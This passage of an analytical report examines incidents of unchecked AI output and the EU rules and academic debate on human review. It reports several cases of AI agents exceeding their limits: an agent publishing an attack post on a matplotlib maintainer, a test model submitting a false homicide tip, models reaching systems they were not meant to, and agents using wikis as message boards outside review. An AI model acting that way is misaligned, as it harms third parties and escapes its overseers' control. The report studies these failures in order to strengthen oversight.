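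The posts mainly harmed the people they insulted, and xAI responded by removing the posts and repairing the system. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company also said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which describes some form of automated review. Automated review suits this kind of failure because the wording alone shows that a post is hateful, whereas Cursor's invented policy read like an ordinary support email.

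In February 2026 an unattended agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The agent had proposed a small change to the code, and Shambaugh had rejected it because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to the post, as Willison (2026) described in *12th February 2026*. The post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

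The agent's anonymous operator later came forward. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator describes a social experiment to find out whether an agent could contribute to software projects on its own. The operator apologised, and claims not to have ordered the post or read it before publication. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's own computer but not the people the agent wrote about, because the agent had its own online accounts.

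Reading the post before it was published would probably have prevented the attack if the operator's account is true, but not if the operator wanted the attack, because the operator would have been the reviewer. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considers both possibilities and points out that the default instructions of OpenClaw, the agent's software, include "be resourceful before asking". An agent can also rewrite those instructions as it works. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog and had not read the full exchange.

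During a test at Anthropic on 18 July 2026, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It entered a made-up sighting of someone matching a description near the scene. The police system marked the tip as spam, so detectives never received it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October.

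The model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. In earlier experiments, automated reviewers also missed most violations of unstated limits. A person asked to approve the form containing the murder tip would very likely have refused, since such a tip from software is plainly false. Blocking all form submissions would have been simpler, though, because the test did not require sending real forms to strangers.

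Anthropic and the police judged the seriousness of such events differently. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The police called the delay in finding and reporting the tip unacceptable. Both judgements are reasonable, because the tip did little damage only thanks to the city's spam filter. Other agencies also received output that Anthropic had not checked. One of its agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026).

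An organisation may not realise that its agents are publishing. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Reviewers cannot check what agents post through channels outside the review process, so the organisation also has to restrict where an agent with web access can write.

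### Errors that got past the people responsible

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited the invented titles to real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had produced it for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* carried it too. Buscaglia admitted using AI and not checking the result. The *Sun-Times* said that its newsroom had neither written nor approved the supplement.

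The writer, the supplier and the newspaper could each have found the error by searching for a few titles. Three independent checks that each catch 60% of errors would together catch about 94%. But each party seems to have relied on another to do the checking, and when everyone does that, no errors are caught.

Readers exposed the list within two days. The newspaper removed the supplement from its digital edition but could not correct the printed copies. It said it would not charge subscribers for the supplement, and King Features stopped working with Buscaglia. Readers lost little more than the time they spent looking for the books, but the newspaper's reputation suffered because of text its own journalists had not seen.

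The consulting firm Deloitte made a similar mistake in a report for Australia's employment department, which paid it about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for people on welfare. After the department published the report in July 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In early October the department replaced it with a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department said that the report's recommendations had not changed.

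Checking that the references existed would have cost little compared with the price of the report. There were about 140, so at two minutes each an assistant could have finished in less than five hours. A senior consultant or civil servant reading the report for its argument would not have noticed the problem, because an invented reference looks like any other. Even a work that exists may not support the claim it is cited for, and checking that takes longer.

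The technology news site Ars Technica made the same kind of error while covering the attack on Shambaugh, publishing an article with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. Shambaugh, whose blog blocks AI tools, guessed that a journalist had asked such a tool for quotations and that it had invented some when it could not open the page. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Searching the original blog post for the quoted sentences would have shown that they were not there.

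Other newsrooms have had similar problems. Tobitt (2026) recounts in *AI in journalism* that the *New York Times* published a quotation from the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI-generated summary of his views. The *Mississippi Free Press* published an AI-written column under the name of an author who did not exist. Its editors became suspicious only when the supposed author sent an invoice under a different name. Close reading might not have exposed the deception, since it concerned who had written the column, but a video call before publication could have.

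### Which errors a reviewer could have stopped

| Case | Who was expected to check | How long the output stood | Who noticed | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Nobody, as far as is known | Apparently about three months or more | A customer | Checking the answer against the policy page |
| Cursor | Nobody | Three hours before a correction | Customers | A required link to a published policy |
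| Grok | Nobody | Up to 16 hours | Users and staff | Testing the update before release |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Nobody, by the operator's account | Days at least | Shambaugh | Review by a well-meaning operator |
| False police tip | Nobody | 72 days before discovery | Anthropic | A block on submitting forms |
| Summer reading list | Writer, supplier and newspaper | Two days online, permanently in print | Readers | Searching for the titles |
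| Deloitte's report | Consultants and department | About three months | An academic | Looking up the references |
| Ars Technica | Journalists and editors | Less than a day | Shambaugh | Comparing quotations with the blog post |

An attentive reader could have recognised three of these failures from the text alone, namely Grok's posts, the attack on Shambaugh and the false tip. To recognise the other five, a reader would have had to compare the text with an outside source, such as a policy page or a library catalogue. All three cases with a responsible person are among these five. That fits the experiments in which people accepted wrong answers because the answers looked reasonable.

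Selection could also explain this pattern. If editors stop nearly every hateful draft but few invented references, the errors that reach the public will be mostly invented references. The three cases show what kind of error gets past a reader, but they provide very little evidence of how many errors readers stop.

The three incidents are better evidence that a named responsible person may do no real checking than that checking fails, because nobody has shown that anyone looked up the books, references or quotations and still approved them. An organisation that wants evidence of checking could ask the reviewer to record the source for each quotation and reference, so that a colleague can check a sample.

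### What the organisations changed

None of the organisations behind the first five incidents is known to have responded by having a person approve every output. Cursor refunded the customer and began to label AI-written support emails, but kept AI as the first filter for support. With the label, customers know to be cautious, but the answers are no more accurate. Nolan (2025) reported in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* that by December 2025 Cursor had also automated about 80% of its own employees' support requests. An unattended agent is safer there because employees can usually recognise and report a wrong answer about their own company more easily than customers can.

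Anthropic went further and stopped the test that had produced the false tip. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Removing access works even when no reviewer is paying attention, but it is possible only where the agent can do its job without reaching the public, which a customer service agent cannot.

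The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known example of a business that automated customer service and then brought people back. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, reduced the time to resolve a request from 11 minutes to under two, and cut repeat enquiries by 25%. It reported that customers were as satisfied as with human staff and expected the assistant to increase profit by $40 million that year.

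In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always speak to a person. Goldman's article on Cursor attributes the change to complaints about the chatbot's hallucinations, while Siemiatkowski spoke more broadly about quality. Klarna did not publish a measure of the decline that could be compared with its earlier satisfaction figures.

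Klarna's reversal was limited. In November 2025 the company said that its assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than before, and had saved $60 million. Customers could talk to the new employees instead of the AI, but the employees did not approve the AI's replies. Klarna combined an autonomous system with human help on request. This would have done little for Moffatt, who had no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer before buying the tickets.

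Klarna's first figures may also explain why it did not choose output review. At 2.3 million conversations a month, a gain of $40 million a year is about $1.45 per conversation. If a conversation contains five replies and a half-minute check costs 25 cents, approving them all would cost $1.25 and use up most of the gain. It would also make customers wait mid-chat. Selective review of, say, one reply in ten would cost about 12 cents per conversation, but Klarna would need a reliable way to choose which replies to check.

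### What incidents cannot show

Errors caught in review rarely become news. In the example of the online shop, an employee who approves every reply stops four bad ones a day and misses two. Over a year, the employee stops 1,460 bad replies and misses 730. If one of those 730 is reported in the news, the public record will contain one failure of human review and none of its successes. Without review, the shop would publish 2,190 bad replies a year, and at the same rate, three would be reported.

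Comparing the two groups of incidents requires knowing how many outputs each mode produced. Suppose researchers found ten incidents in each group. If people had reviewed 10 million outputs and left 100 million unreviewed, the incident rate would be ten times as high with review. Swapping those volumes would make the rate ten times as high without review. Nobody has counted these outputs across organisations, so the eight cases above cannot show which mode is safer.

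Even the true totals would not show how well review works, because organisations tend to use reviewers where errors have serious consequences or the audience is large. A wrong reference in a government report is also more newsworthy than one in a chat that a single customer reads. Chance affects which errors become known too. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued a claim for less than C$900, and Cursor's customers belong to online communities that quickly spread news of software problems. The Philadelphia tip became public because Anthropic searched its own records and reported what it found, and a company that never searches will appear to have made fewer errors.

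Each collection of incidents has its own criteria for inclusion. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach and deception, and 25 involve both. An honest mistake, such as misstating a refund policy, would not qualify. METR adds cases as it finds them, so a longer list could mean that agents are behaving worse, that more people are using them or that METR has searched more thoroughly.

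Anthropic has published one of the few incident counts that come with a total number of runs. After OpenAI disclosed a security incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and flagged six in which models had reached systems they were not supposed to, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out*. That is about one in 23,500, but with only six cases, the true rate could plausibly be between one in 11,000 and one in 64,000, even if the review missed nothing. The runs were security tests in which the models were supposed to attack simulated targets, so the rate does not apply to customer service or publishing.

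## The law and the argument over requiring human review

In most of these incidents, the organisation alone decided whether anyone would check the AI system's output, although customers and readers bore part of the risk. The European Union's AI Act limits that freedom by requiring that people can oversee certain high-risk systems and that some AI-written text is labelled unless a person has reviewed it.

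### What EU law requires in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on enforcing this duty, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

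Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, so monitoring can satisfy it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The test under Article 22 is whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 requires the oversight to be effective. The paper argues that a person who really monitors a system can protect people better than one who approves every decision without much thought.

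Article 14 does not yet apply. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The law postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*. Even then, Article 14 would probably not cover an agent that answers questions about parcels and returns.

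Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers many ordinary public-facing systems. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A shop that develops its own chatbot and runs it under its own name counts as a provider.

Under Article 50(4), an organisation that uses AI to write or alter published text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it used AI. It doesn't have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

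The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public health and consumer safety. A weather institute's storm warning on social media qualifies, but a product description that makes no claims about matters such as health or safety does not. On this reading, the shop's public reply about a late parcel needs no label under Article 50(4), but a public reply about whether a recalled kettle is safe probably needs one. A private email with the same advice does not count as published.

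A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

### What counts as review

The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that an editor or similar authority can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and actually uses that power. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must be ultimately legally responsible for the publication and have contact details that readers can easily find.

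Suppose the shop's agent writes an article for the shop's website about a kettle recall.

| What happens before publication | Label required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the article | Yes | No review took place |
| A second AI system checks the facts and an employee corrects the grammar | Yes | Automated and superficial checks do not count |
| A safety specialist checks the models and advice against the manufacturer's notice, and the shop takes editorial responsibility | No | The article meets both conditions |
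| The specialist does the same, but an AI system then rewrites the advice | Yes | A substantive AI change after approval cancels the exception |

The unreviewed article can appear within minutes, with an "AI" icon near the headline. That speed is of some use in a product recall. Readers can learn from the icon where the text came from, but not whether it is accurate. If the article leaves out one of the dangerous models, a reader who owns it may keep using it despite the icon.

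The specialist could catch the omission before anyone reads the article, but if the specialist misses it, the false article appears without a label. At a catch rate of 60%, 40 in every 100 such errors would reach readers without a label, and at 14%, 86 would. The exception applies in both cases, provided that the reviewer examined the substance.

An authority may also struggle to tell a careful review from a quick glance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe their review staff and procedures, but they don't have to document individual reviews. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way and, according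 to the guidelines, should expect more requests for information. Neither document requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

Article 50(4) does not make review compulsory, because a publisher can always choose the label instead. Adding the label takes almost no work, while a proper review takes a specialist's time. A publisher that expects the label to put readers off may therefore be tempted to do a quick check and call it a review. The guidelines don't allow this, but they can be enforced only if someone discovers that the review was inadequate.

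The definition of review fits a newspaper better than a system such as Community Notes. Volunteers there decide which AI-written notes appear, but they need no professional knowledge and take no legal responsibility for the notes, so it is unclear whether their ratings would count as review. If they do not, a label that readers see only after opening a note's detail page might not be enough, because the European Commission's code requires a label that people notice without taking any action.

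### How much control to keep

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people increase as people cede more control to an agent. They distinguish five levels by how much the model determines what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output does not affect the program's course. At the fourth, the model chooses which of the developer's functions to run, in what order and for how long. At the fifth, which they call full autonomy, the model writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance.

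The last step matters most for security. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code available to the agent and can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code may find ways around such restrictions that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues accept that greater autonomy can make agents more useful, but they find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They favour semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

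Their conclusion does not require anyone to review public text. The shop's agent could post 300 unread replies a day without being fully autonomous in this sense, because it uses only the tools the shop has given it. Their broader claim that risk grows at each level does apply to the shop, but some added risk may be acceptable if customers get useful answers at midnight.

As an alternative to a general prohibition, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" that describe how an agent behaves. The body could permit more autonomy where the evidence supported it. The proposal answers the objection about usefulness better than the one about security, because it is hard to certify behaviour that nobody has anticipated.

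Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People recognised the error by comparing separate warning systems. The case supports human control, but it also shows that people need independent information to use that control well. A reviewer who can compare a draft with the original recall notice has such information.

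People who override an automatic system can make things worse if they have poor information. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps that the automatic safety system had started. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and the available readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much.

Anthropic advised lawmakers in February 2026 not to prescribe particular forms of human involvement. It argued that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that the law should focus instead on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene. Anthropic based this advice on records of experienced users moving from approving actions to monitoring them, which show what users prefer rather than what is safe. Its later experiment with professional testers,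 who approved about 86% of dangerous commands, supports the advice more strongly.

Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from a rule that lets them run with fewer interruptions. Its evidence also comes mainly from software, and monitoring works less well for public text, because readers may see a dangerous answer before anyone deletes it.

Anthropic's proposed standard can also become a formality. A company could give an employee a stop button but so much other work that they never look at the agent's output, and so could not intervene in practice. Article 14 will have the same problem, because it also depends on what people are able to do.

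### Whether a weak check is worse than none

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies, mostly proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode computer recommendations that defendants be released, which led to more detention.

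Green's second criticism is that such rules make poor systems look acceptable. Officials can answer complaints about an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, even if that person catches few errors. People also tend to trust an AI system more when they know a person is involved, according to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025). A weak check could therefore leave the public less protected than no check, if it leads an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

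In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the estimate. Green points out that an estimate serves no purpose if it never changes a sentence. If it does change sentences, its quality matters, and the judge's discretion does not guarantee that quality.

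Most of Green's evidence comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge cannot check such a prediction when making the decision, but the shop's reviewer can often check a draft against the returns policy. Better information also helped people stop far more malicious requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The evidence therefore does not justify concluding that people cannot oversee AI systems in general. Green also says that how much oversight can achieve is an open question, and mentions promising methods such as having people form a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's.

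Green wants a government agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's report, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. Green does not want governments to remove the human check and let the algorithms decide. This procedure suits a welfare office better than a shop, which has no comparable democratic process, but a company could still be required to produce the evidence.

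### Who takes the blame, and who answers

Human review that rarely works can still determine who gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this comparison, the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, despite having had little control over the technology.

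At Three Mile Island, early headlines blamed the operators, although the control room's design had misled them and managers had ignored a recurring fault. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local police chief quickly suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported in preliminary findings that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking. They also examined whether the driver had been looking at the road. Elish argues that the public blames operators in such cases for more than they controlled, without claiming that they did nothing wrong.

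The public does not blame the operator for every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, but the public blamed the manufacturer and its software rather than the technicians. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the fault, and that investigators had worked on the case for months before the press reported it. The article is about public blame, not legal liability.

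The shop's reviewer could easily become a crumple zone. If an employee with half a minute per draft misses a false claim about a kettle, the company's log will show the employee's approval, but not that a manager set the pace or that the draft came without the recall notice. The EU rules give the employee some legal protection. The European Commission's guidelines do not treat employees who follow their employer's instructions as separate users of the AI system, and a company can hold editorial responsibility itself. Fines should therefore fall on the company, but Article 50 does not prevent it from dismissing the reviewer.

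There is still a good case for a named, accountable reviewer, even one who catches few errors. A customer who relied on a false answer needs someone who must explain it and can correct it. A reviewer who must answer for a text has a reason to refuse it or demand more time, and an employer that receives such a demand can't easily claim later that it didn't know about the problem. Review with a low catch rate can also be worthwhile when errors are costly. If a bad reply cost the shop 5,000 units, review would break even at a catch rate of about 1%.

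Accountability alone does not make reviewers accurate. The physicians who sent patients drafts with errors were accountable for them. Accountability also does not always require someone to read each output. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's answer, although nobody is known to have checked it. Accountability is therefore a stronger argument for naming a responsible publisher than for reviewing every text.

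An organisation that uses reviewers should match their responsibility to their control over the review, which addresses most of Elish's concern. A reviewer who can block a text, consult the sources and decide how long to spend can fairly be held responsible for the result. If a manager allows only half a minute for each draft, the manager should be held responsible for the errors that reviewers cannot catch in that time.

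### An act of review or evidence that it works

None of these writers defends a check in which someone carelessly clicks to approve. They disagree about what an organisation should have to show before it uses an AI system. Green would require evidence that the oversight works. Anthropic would accept any arrangement in which people can monitor and intervene effectively. That would also require evidence if regulators took the word "effectively" seriously. Mitchell and colleagues would restrict what the agent can do, partly because they do not expect people to foresee everything it might do.

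*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two ways regulators might test compliance with Article 14. An auditor using a checklist would confirm, for example, that staff had been trained and could override the system. An auditor running an empirical test would measure how effectively staff oversaw the system in their own workplace. The shop could pass a checklist with a training record and a working "block" button. To pass an empirical test, it would have to show how many bad replies its reviewers stopped, which it could perhaps measure by planting some.

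According to Elish, aviation regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. Research has long found that people handle such sudden handovers badly, but regulators do not certify the pilot and the autopilot as a single system. A regulator could make the same mistake with a publishing agent by testing the software and confirming that a reviewer exists, without testing how well the reviewer catches the software's errors.

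A rule that requires only an act of review is still much easier to apply, especially for small publishers. A useful measurement takes about 100 planted errors, so a publisher with one AI-written article a week would need almost two years to complete it, even if it planted an error in every draft. Its reviewers might also learn to expect the planted errors, which would make the result too favourable.

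Press freedom is another reason for caution. An authority that could order a newspaper's editors to catch a larger share of errors would have to decide which statements were errors, and so could influence political coverage. Under the European Commission's code, the commitment on review must not affect media freedom or editorial independence. Protecting that freedom is a reason to require less evidence from newspapers than from a company whose agent answers thousands of customers about refunds.

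The two kinds of rule also treat automated reviewers differently. If an automated reviewer caught 89% of a publisher's errors and its employees caught 14%, a rule based on evidence would favour the automated reviewer. Under Article 50(4), automated review cannot replace human review, however accurate it is. This makes little sense if the only aim is to reduce errors, but more if readers are also entitled to know whether a person has examined the text and someone is responsible for it.

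Article 50(4) therefore requires any publisher that wants to omit the label to carry out a review. Article 14 refers to effective oversight, which could support a demand for evidence that the oversight works, but regulators will not apply it before December 2027. Until then, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, only contracts can settle whether the human safeguard in a high-risk system is real. A business customer can insist that the reviewers be tested before it signs, but members of the public who read an agent's posts have no contract through which to demand a test.
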